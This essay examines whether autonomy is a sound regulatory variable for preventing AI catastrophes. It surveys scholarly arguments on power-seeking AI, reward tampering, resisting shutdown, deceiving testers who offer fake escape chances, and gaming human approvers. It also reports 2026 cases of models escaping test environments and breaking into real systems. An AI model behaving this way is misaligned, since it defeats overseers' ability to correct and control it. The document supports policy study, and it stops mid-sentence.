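# Is Autonomy the Right Thing to Regulate to Prevent AI Catastrophes?

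## What autonomy is, and what a regulatory variable must do

In debates over AI policy, autonomy is the extent to which an AI system decides and acts without a human directing or approving its steps. Some researchers see autonomy as the main source of catastrophic risk from AI (the chance of mass death or irreversible damage to society) and want the law to limit autonomy. Critics doubt that autonomy distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones.

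A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can run in two different ways. In a chat window, it answers a question about a company's computer network with a few paragraphs of text, and nothing more happens until a person reads them and acts. The same model can also be connected to the internet, a command line and a set of passwords, and instructed to find and repair the network's faults. It then produces a plan, runs a command, processes the result and runs another, perhaps for hours. The two cases differ only in the software around the model and in what the person does.

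*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides that surrounding software into two parts. The "scaffold" gives the model access to particular programs and services. The "harness" runs the loop of planning, acting and observing, and turns the model's text into actions. It can also hold approval checkpoints, which determine how autonomous the system is. A system that waits for a person's approval before every command will run to the end of its task without waiting if the checkpoints are removed.

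Users often change this setting. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, requires approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. The company's researchers therefore call autonomy "not a fixed property of a model or system" and attribute it jointly to the model's behavior, the user's oversight and the product's design.

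Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also separate autonomy from capability. They hold the model, its software and its computer fixed, give it one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and describe five versions with different levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user does the research while the system suggests search queries. At the highest, the system delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the activity logs or press an emergency off-switch. A very capable system can still be closely supervised, though the separation is not perfect, since leaving a system alone for a day is of little use if it goes wrong within minutes.

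### The terms

Capability is what a system can do at its best, whether or not its operators permit it. The action space is narrower because it includes only the actions a system is both able and permitted to take. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between action space and autonomy with a program that works through sums in the background all day, unsupervised, but can reach only a calculator. The program is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats action space and autonomy as independent axes. The law can limit the action space by restricting which data and systems a program may reach, or limit autonomy by reserving certain decisions for people.

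An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools such as a browser or a command line. An AI system is itself called a tool if it returns an output and leaves all action to a person. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI emphasizes the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's direction of its own process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. That would be awkward in a statute, because a developer could take a product out of the category by adding an approval button. It seems better to use "agent" to describe how a system works and "autonomy" to describe how much supervision it gets.

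Narrow systems, built for one kind of task, can be autonomous too. Reid and colleagues point out that self-driving cars and chess engines run the same kind of loop as language-model agents. The new feature of language-model agents is their generality.

### Choosing ends and choosing means

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study by legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London, distinguishes goal autonomy, the power to choose ends, from solution autonomy, the power to choose means. In their account, only the human user has goal autonomy today. The agent has solution autonomy because it works out the steps, revises them as information comes in, recruits other AI systems to help, and acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making payments.

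*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, also leaves ownership of the goal with the human at every level of autonomy. As the level rises, the agent takes over executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking down the goal, and finally interpreting it. At that last stage, ends become harder to distinguish from means. Suppose a manager instructs an agent to keep a warehouse stocked as cheaply as possible. Someone or something must decide how empty a shelf may get and whether a supplier's losses count as a cost. If the agent decides, it is partly choosing the ends, even though a person wrote the instruction.

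The distinction matters because some fears about autonomy apply even to machines without goals of their own. Reed and colleagues argue that solution autonomy is enough to make an agent's actions unexpected, and that an agent might even break constraints that keep it from its assigned goal. If they are right that today's commercial agents do not set their own goals, a law that prohibited only goal autonomy would not apply to those agents.

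*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) offers a rival definition, under which a system is autonomous when nobody retains authority over it, regardless of where its goals came from or how it pursues them. An agent that works unattended for a month is not autonomous if its owner keeps authority over it, while an agent whose maker gives it fixed orders and keeps no authority is autonomous from its first step. This definition captures something people fear, but it is harder to use for regulation because authority can persist on paper long after anyone has stopped watching. Under the definition by direction and approval, autonomy comes in degrees and increases as supervision loosens, even while somebody is still formally in charge.

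### Three routes to catastrophe

Researchers sort the risks of AI in several ways. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, cites a division into accident, misuse and structural risks, the last arising from AI's effects on society at large. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries back, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. For a law about autonomy, it helps to sort risks by who or what is aiming at the harmful result.

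An AI system could contribute to a regional blackout through misuse, an accident or loss of control. In misuse, a person intends the harm and an AI system helps bring it about, as when an attacker has a language model write software that shuts down the power grid. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and the system is pursuing the goal its operators gave it. For example, an agent that balances the grid's load might misread a sensor and trip breakers across the region before an engineer can react. In loss of control, the system causes harm by pursuing ends its operators do not want, and they cannot stop it. An agent might take over the grid's controls to keep its own computers running, and block the engineers who try to shut it off.

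Loss of control has the least settled meaning. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. They also distinguish an active from a passive form. In the active form, a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, as in the last grid example. In the passive form, people hand over one decision after another, because competitors do or because the results have been good, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any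 AI gaining it, which would make some very large accidents count as loss of control.

A person who approves each step is a safeguard against accidents and loss of control. In cases of misuse, however, that person may be the one who wants the harm, and a rule that requires their approval leaves the decision to them.

### What a regulatory variable has to do

A regulatory variable is the measured property that determines which rules apply to a system. AI law can use a variable to trigger duties or can set a limit on it, just as road law uses a truck's weight to determine which license the driver needs and sets a maximum for its speed.

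The EU's AI Act has a trigger of this sort. Developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. An autonomy limit would cap how far a system may act before a human must approve. Feng and colleagues propose something close to this, which they call "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, software and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed.

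A ceiling needs a better variable than a trigger does, because a company caught by mistake loses the use of its product under a ceiling but does some paperwork and an evaluation under a trigger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the amount of computation used in training as a first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. They concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they would generally not use it to determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take.

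Heim and Koessler's list of the features that make training computation useful supplies most of a general set of tests:

1. The variable tracks the harm. Systems that score higher should be more likely to cause a catastrophe, or capable of a worse one.
2. Regulators can measure it before the harm. Developers can estimate training computation before training starts. Autonomy takes its final shape only when somebody deploys the system.
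3. Outsiders can verify it. The companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a developer used. Approval settings often sit inside a customer's own software, and Anthropic acknowledges that an agent which looks autonomous from its side may have human reviewers further down the line.
4. It is hard to game. A developer who cuts training computation to escape a threshold generally ends up with a weaker model, so evasion partly defeats itself. An approval button that the user clicks without reading lowers autonomy only on paper.
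5. It costs little in lost benefits. Heim and Koessler make a narrower point, that computation rises with a developer's spending and so spares small firms. A ceiling calls for a wider one, which takes in the harmless uses a rule would prevent and also displacement, the movement of regulated work to places with weaker rules.

The fifth test also has a basis in law. Schuett derives several requirements for legal definitions from higher-ranking law, including the EU's principle of proportionality, which bars measures that go further than their objective requires. Definitions should also be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. One candidate he considers, "automated decision-making", is close to autonomy. It means the ability to make decisions without human involvement, and European data protection law already uses the term. Schuett classes it as a capability,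 and he judges that definitions based on capabilities do well on precision and ease of use but fit poorly, because they include systems that need no regulation and miss some that do.

### Too much and too little

Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that the regulation's objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the objective requires regulating. Schuett's example of over-inclusion is a definition of AI so broad that it covers game-playing programs. A grid shows where each failure would fall for a rule based on autonomy.

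| | Low catastrophic potential | High catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | An agent that checks the health of a computer system around the clock | An agent that breaks into computer networks without step-by-step direction |
| Low autonomy | An autocomplete feature whose every suggestion a programmer accepts or rejects | A chatbot that answers the questions of someone trying to make a biological weapon |

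The health monitor example comes from Anthropic's data. The company had its own model score nearly a million agent actions for autonomy and risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine system checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. The risk scores reflect everyday consequences and were not meant to measure the chance of mass death, though it is hard to see how a status check could cause everyday harm or mass death.

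Incidents like the network intruder example have already happened. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models broke into three real companies' systems during a security exercise, after looking up details on the web and guessing the logins. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. These intrusions fell far short of catastrophe, but the example belongs in its cell because the same skill could cause one if used against a hospital network or a power grid.

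Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A chatbot of this kind only returns text, and a person has to take any action.

A rule based only on autonomy would cover the top row. It would be over-inclusive because it covers the health monitor, and under-inclusive because it misses the chatbot. How much either error matters depends partly on how many systems are in each cell and partly on how bad the worst of them is, since missing a single system could do more harm than needlessly burdening thousands. It also depends on the rule's purpose. Omitting the chatbot is a serious error if a legislature wants to prevent every AI catastrophe, but not if it wants to prevent loss of control and leaves biological weapons to other laws.

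The cells classify deployments, and one general-purpose model could appear in all four, so a regulator who tests only the model cannot tell which cell a given use belongs in. The two axes are also not fully independent. Removing the approval steps from the calculator program would change very little, but removing them from an agent with administrator access to a power company's systems would raise its autonomy and might also raise its catastrophic potential. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often greater autonomy raises catastrophic potential, and by how much.

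## How autonomy could lead to catastrophe

The case for regulating autonomy rests mainly on loss of control. In this scenario, a system plans far ahead to reach a goal. Power (money, computers, influence or freedom from interference) would help with almost any goal, so the system plans to acquire it. Human correction would get in the way of the goal, so the system resists it. The system also acts too fast, or in too many places at once, for people to stop it in time. Autonomy matters much more to some of these steps than to others.

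Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in detail. It concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
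- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent what it would gain by holding power over people.

A system could have all three and still need a person's approval for every action, so the argument is not about autonomy as such. It has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
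3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

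Carlsmith gave the first premise, that such systems will become feasible, a probability of about 65%, and all six premises together about 5%. This implies a risk of roughly 8% if the systems do become feasible. By May 2022 he had raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

### Goals and long-range plans

*Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) argues that an AI system must pursue goals to succeed at hard tasks such as novel science. These tasks require reaching a certain outcome despite new and varied obstacles. Nobody can write out the steps in advance, so the system must choose its actions based on their likely results. Developers currently create AI systems by training their behavior, which the paper calls an "incredibly imprecise way to specify goals". A system could behave well throughout its training and still have a goal that its developers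 never wanted.

Carlsmith agrees that usefulness is the best reason to expect planning systems, but he is more cautious. He thinks people have often been wrong to assume that a machine would need whatever abilities humans use for a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage without much understanding of the wider world. A company might also split a chief executive's job among several programs. One would generate plans, another would predict how much each plan would earn, and a third would predict whether a panel of judges would find it legal and ethical. Together the programs would work to raise the company's earnings, even though none of them would do so alone. Splitting up the job leaves natural places for a person to check the work, but Carlsmith thinks competition may push companies to remove those people as they become the slowest part of the process.

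Autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have goals and plans. Under Carlsmith's definition, even a system that can only answer questions may be an agentic planner. A thermostat can run for years without supervision, but it doesn't plan.

How far ahead a system plans also matters. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in *Science* in 2024. The paper focuses on "long-term planning agents", which rank plans by how well each should serve a goal over a long period. In an interview that year with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that some of these agents would be harmless and even "magnificent". But he worries that nobody knows how to build those or tell them from the dangerous ones, so he would bar developers from building highly capable agents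 of this type for now.

A short horizon removes much of the reason to seek power. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. It might not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. He expects many tasks to be like this, but not all. A system told to help a company grow over the next five years would have plenty of time to acquire resources and use them.

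How long a system runs unattended does not reliably indicate how far ahead it plans. A program that checks the health of a computer network may run continuously, but each check takes only seconds. Cohen has also proposed a design called "Boxed Myopic AI", in which a system works with a person inside a sealed room and its reward depends only on what happens before the door opens. The system might understand how its advice would change the outside world, but it would gain no reward from changing it. Cohen concedes that this isolation would make the system inconvenient for some uses. Still, the design would shorten the system's planning horizon without requiring anyone to approve each step.

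### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The next link is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Carlsmith's list of these, drawn from earlier writers, includes staying in operation, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. More money, for example, could help both an agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win a lawsuit.

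He illustrates this with one small experiment. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The players were not rewarded for using the blocks and ramps around them, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and later to lock away a ramp before the seekers could use it. They had learned to control resources because doing so helped them win. This is weak evidence about the real world, because it is unclear how much planning the players did and the researchers were not trying to discourage the behavior.

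Cohen argues for a stronger conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward and learns which actions bring more of it. An article for The Conversation traces this kind of learning problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to divide patients between two untested treatments to cure the most people. Each choice of treatment is an action, and each cure is a reward.

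Cohen's argument, which he developed with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, makes several assumptions about a very advanced learner of this type:

1. It forms and tests hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out in advance that tampering with the process that delivers its reward would bring high reward.
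4. Experimenting with that process is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

Such a system would probably take control of its own reward and set it to the maximum. Its remaining incentive would be to prevent anyone from interrupting that reward. The chance of interruption would never reach zero, and the system could always use more energy to reduce it. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

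The argument does not apply to every AI system. In the 2024 interview, Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners that got most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a bigger part of training, which brings current models closer to the kind he worries about. The argument also depends heavily on the fifth assumption, which presupposes that a takeover is possible, and much of the dispute is about whether it is.

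Carlsmith raises some difficulties with his own argument. An electrical grid controller might wrongly send power to only one of two towns during storms, yet never try to acquire computers or resist its engineers. Training might also teach systems not to consider plans that involve seizing power. He doubts this would be easy, because the system would have to keep ignoring a useful option it could recognize. He also considers the objection that most people do not spend their lives seeking power, and answers that most have little chance of getting it. Most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar check, even though few try to build a billion-dollar company.

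His later essay concedes that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. It is not enough that power would be of some use to a system. Seizing power has to look better, by the system's own standards, than the best alternative that stays within the rules. Suppose that *p* is the chance of success, *S* the value of succeeding, *F* the value of failing, *C* the cost of whatever the system would have to do along the way, and *N* the value of the best permitted alternative. Roughly, the attempt is worthwhile only if:

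*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *N*

Carlsmith's example is an employee thinking of hacking her company's payment system. Good security lowers *p*, the threat of prison lowers *F*, a conscience raises *C*, and a good salary raises *N*.

Much of the older literature describes a system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. In that case *p* is close to 1 and *F* hardly matters. *C* is also small, because the system can choose a route it has little aversion to. The outcome then depends only on whether *S* exceeds *N*, so even a slight preference for power is enough. For weaker systems every term matters, and the inference from "power would be useful" to "the system will seize it" is much less secure.

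Autonomy mainly affects *p*. Requiring human approval makes an unauthorized attempt harder to carry out but does not change the system's preferences. Carlsmith calls such measures "option control" and distinguishes them from "motivation control", which shapes those preferences. Removing human approval therefore makes power-seeking more dangerous in a system that already has a reason to seek power, but does not create that reason.

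### Resistance to correction

Carlsmith contrasts loss of control with nuclear contamination, which is hard to contain but does not try to spread. An agent that seeks power might work against the people trying to contain it by copying itself, misleading them about its goals, or blocking a shutdown. It would not need a survival instinct to do this, because a capable planner could take into account that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task.

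Resistance would also make dangerous systems hard to identify. A tester cannot safely give a powerful agent a real opportunity to escape, because it might succeed. The tester can offer a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognizes the fake has good reason to behave well until its developers deploy it. Cohen says researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tests work on the best agents of the day, and those results would not apply to later agents that can recognize a test. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds the simpler possibility that an agent might act harmlessly until a date by which its owners will have put it to use. It might also behave well most of the time and exploit moments when it is unsupervised.

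A system that needs approval for each action can still resist correction by deceiving or persuading the person who approves. So resistance does not require autonomy, but autonomy makes it much easier, because an unsupervised agent does not have to give anyone a false explanation and nobody is there to become suspicious.

Some systems might cause a catastrophe without resisting anyone. Carlsmith argues that the harm from a system that does not seek power is easier to limit, because the system has only the power it started with and will not try to keep it. This limits the harm less if people have already given the system control of weapons. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale, on which a system at the first level achieves set objectives, one at the second adapts to a changing environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives.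 It argues that autonomous weapons at the second level are enough to pose an existential threat if they lack responsible human oversight. It does not explain how such weapons would endanger humanity as a whole, but it does seem that a machine pursuing an assigned target can kill many people without choosing a goal of its own.

### Speed and scale

Autonomy most directly affects the last link. If an agent takes one action per second for a day, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of its 86,400 actions would need 240 hours. The company could hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or take the cheapest option and let most actions pass unread.

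Developers already have more records than people can read. In 2026, Anthropic ran an automated search of 141,000 cybersecurity test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the search initially missed one of the four cases. The company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

Developers could use AI systems to supervise other AI systems in a chain, with weaker ones checking stronger ones. Cohen does not trust this arrangement when the systems are reinforcement learners. The strongest could take control of every system's rewards and set them all to the maximum, so its overseers would have no incentive to stop it. This would take very little coordination, since the strongest system would act alone and the others would only have to let it. He is more optimistic about overseers that imitate people,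 because a chain of them would behave something like a human organization.

Speed is also dangerous in accidents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A warning system that launched the response itself, before anyone had time to check, would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it had no goals or plans.

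Autonomy amplifies misuse by sparing people much of the labor of pursuing a harmful goal. Smith (2025) reports that Anthropic stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack in which AI did most of the work, though people chose to mount it. Attackers have continued to try, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over eight months, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2024 that growing capability and autonomy might soon "massively amplify AI's impact", with malicious uses among the risks.

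### The sceptics' reply

Some scholars think the argument that autonomy could lead to catastrophe rests on a mistaken picture of machines. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AI with the full range of human mental abilities an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project (2024) summarized an earlier version of the case, which holds that it is a mistake to attribute human-like goals, desires and a wish for self-preservation to machines, or to assume that superior calculating power would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. The sceptics fear that these errors divert attention from the immediate risks of particular AI applications and lead to overregulation and centralized control of the digital economy.

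The first objection works against anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine must want to survive, but it has less force against Carlsmith, who asks only whether a system's behavior is close enough to planning for people to predict it by treating it as planning. A chess program has no desire to win in the human sense, but an opponent who expects it to leave its queen undefended will usually lose. Carlsmith does take part of the objection seriously, and he names his concepts of planning and strategic awareness among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead, because a system might fit them loosely and still not behave as the argument predicts.

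The second objection seems stronger. Intelligence does not by itself provide factories, soldiers or legal authority, and the people who control those things can refuse to cooperate. This lowers *p* and casts doubt on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that some power-seeking will grow until nearly everyone is powerless. However, an AI system would not need unlimited control to cause mass death, since controlling a few power grids or weapons might be enough.

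In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad notes that a critic of the argument could also say that developers may be unable to build powerful enough systems by 2070, or that financial and political obstacles may weaken the incentive to build them. Feasibility is harder to doubt now than when Carlsmith wrote in 2021, at least for hacking, one of the capabilities on his list.

### Models that entered real systems in 2026

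On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, described three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case that its earlier search had missed.

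The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorized actions online. The Claude models in all these incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that the released versions have, as is usual in such tests.

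Anthropic assessed its own four incidents in September and judged the behavior misaligned, meaning that it departed from what developers intend because the system's aims were at fault. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. It has also agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate independently with access to transcripts and staff.

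These incidents support some links in the chain better than others. The models pursued goals through a series of steps and were skilled enough to enter real networks. Anthropic's four cases show little sign of the middle links, since the models were pursuing tasks people had given them and did not hide what they did. These cases look more like accidents than attempts to gain power. Such an accident could still be catastrophic if the network belonged to a power company.

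It is less clear that human approval would have prevented these intrusions. A person who read each command might have noticed that the target was a real company. But the testers also thought the models had no internet access, and a reviewer who thought the same could well have approved the commands. The misconfiguration had enlarged the models' action space by giving them internet access, so blocking that access would have stopped the intrusions at any level of autonomy. That fix does not apply to the British case, where the testers intended the model to have internet access.

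### Whether every risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim than Carlsmith or Cohen. They find that risks to people increase as users give up control to an agent, and they conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Their finding comes from a qualitative review of research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and their benefits and harms, and from these derived 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. They then reasoned about how each value would fare at five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on how a program runs to one that writes and runs new code.

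| Effect of greater autonomy | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk rises | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| A risk already present in the underlying model rises | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Both risks and benefits appear | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability |

Greater autonomy can make an agent less secure. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can block its communication with outsiders. At the fifth, the agent can write code that opens a breach nobody foresaw. Greater autonomy can also make an agent more assistive, which has benefits and risks. An agent that needs less guidance can help a blind person find a way through a busy staircase, but agents may also take people's jobs.

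The review usefully lists what could go wrong, but it does not measure how much risk rises with autonomy. It contains no accident rates and does not weight the values, so a loss of consistency and a loss of human life each count as one entry. Some entries are also debatable. The researchers mark the risks of humanlikeness as rising, but they explain that every level carries them. They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", although their appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit.

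*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) makes the related claim that a more autonomous system has all the risks of less autonomous ones, plus new ones. In its examples, even a fairly simple system can be misused. A system that learns during operation can also exploit flaws in its instructions or tamper with its rewards. One that works with people and other AI systems can deceive or persuade them into unauthorized actions. At the highest level of autonomy, a system that can modify or copy itself might escape a closed test environment and spread.

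This is plausible as a rough pattern, but the paper's six levels do not guarantee it. A supervisor cannot observe a system's workings at the second level but can again at the third level and above, so a risk that comes from hidden workings could disappear at those higher levels. Human approval also creates a risk that a tired reviewer approves a dangerous action and everyone else assumes that somebody checked it.

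Even if the superset claim were true, it would be about the kinds of risk, not their total size. Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a longer list of possible failures doesn't determine either one. A chatbot that millions of people use could do more harm through misuse than a single self-copying program in a well-guarded laboratory.

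## How autonomy is measured

Capping autonomy, or testing whether risk rises with it, requires a way to measure it. Researchers have proposed several measures, and the same agent can score high on one and low on another because they capture different things. Some measure what an agent's operator permits it to do without human involvement. Others measure how developers designed its software, how much it can achieve without help, or how it tends to behave.

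### Levels of permission

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls, meaning which steps the program takes and when.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | The whole program |
| 2. Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| 3. Tool call | How the program runs a function, such as a web search | What the program does |
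| 4. Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing within the program |

On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, a program that forwards an email to one of two departments, depending on whether a model decides it is a complaint, is a router. Anyone who can see the software could place most programs on this scale without running them. But the scale doesn't account for human approval. An agent that writes new code and runs it only after a programmer agrees fits the top level, even though the programmer can stop every step. Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so it is unclear whether an agent confined to a sealed computer counts.

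The levels that Feng and colleagues propose come closer to autonomy as a matter of direction and approval, because they depend on the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent both plan and work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and acts but regularly seeks the user's advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
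4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs or switch the agent off.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 can be small. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask the user what the report should look like, while a level 4 agent would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it.

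Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned agent could get risky actions approved by exploiting inattentive users. An agent may also fail to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Their definition poses another problem for lawmakers because the "user" can be another AI system. An agent that consults a supervising program at every step would have low autonomy on this scale even if no person were involved. A statute that borrowed the scale would have to specify that the user is human.

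The scale is the basis for their proposed autonomy certificates. To get one, a developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own private tests.

For those tests, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The certifier picks a pass mark, say 80% of a set of tasks, and runs the agent without help. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a person starts giving approvals, and a pass puts the agent at level 4. If it still fails, the person also gives advice, and so on down the scale. Placing an agent at level 1 could take five rounds of testing, though a certifier could save time by guessing the agent's level and starting there.

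This test seems to mix autonomy with ability, which Feng and colleagues deliberately separate elsewhere. The same agent could be at level 5 on easy tasks and level 3 on hard ones. Worse, a reckless agent that never asks anyone anything and does the work badly would get a low level, because it needs a lot of help to pass. A certificate based on that result would describe the agent as closely supervised.

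They also give a reason not to put too much weight on the gap between the top two levels. Some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a warning sign. An agent that earns money alone would trigger the warning, while one that needs a single click of approval might not, even though the two pose similar risks if the user is willing to click.

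### Scoring an agent from its code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to score agents without running them. They read the code that connects a language model to its tools and users, and rated it on five attributes. They tested the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers scored each application, then reached a consensus.

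The table gives the two ends of each scale and how closely the researchers agreed before they reached consensus. The agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine | 0.60 |
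| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end to interactions | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Agreement across all ratings was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions, and seven got it for lack of human involvement.

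Code inspection is cheap, can start early in development, and carries no risk that a dangerous agent will cause harm during the test. But the researchers agreed least about what actions an agent could take, which a regulator would badly want to know. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the full list of possible actions may not be visible in one place.

Even human involvement is harder to judge from code than it seems. AutoGen's setting for it has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but if the developer has given it an automatic reply, it may continue without that input after a delay. An application can also contain several agents of which only one ever consults a person, as in two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG. Dream Team got the highest autonomy score for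 human involvement and GraphRAG got the lowest, perhaps because the person was a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG.

Cihon and colleagues sensibly report the five scores separately. Two of them, actions and environment, describe an agent's action space, and adding these to the others would give similar totals to a powerful agent under close supervision and a weak agent with no supervision. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how users and agents interact once the agent is running.

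### How much an agent can do without help

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon from METR, the evaluation organization that is also investigating Anthropic's 2026 incidents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The length is the time that a human expert needs. METR estimates it in four steps:

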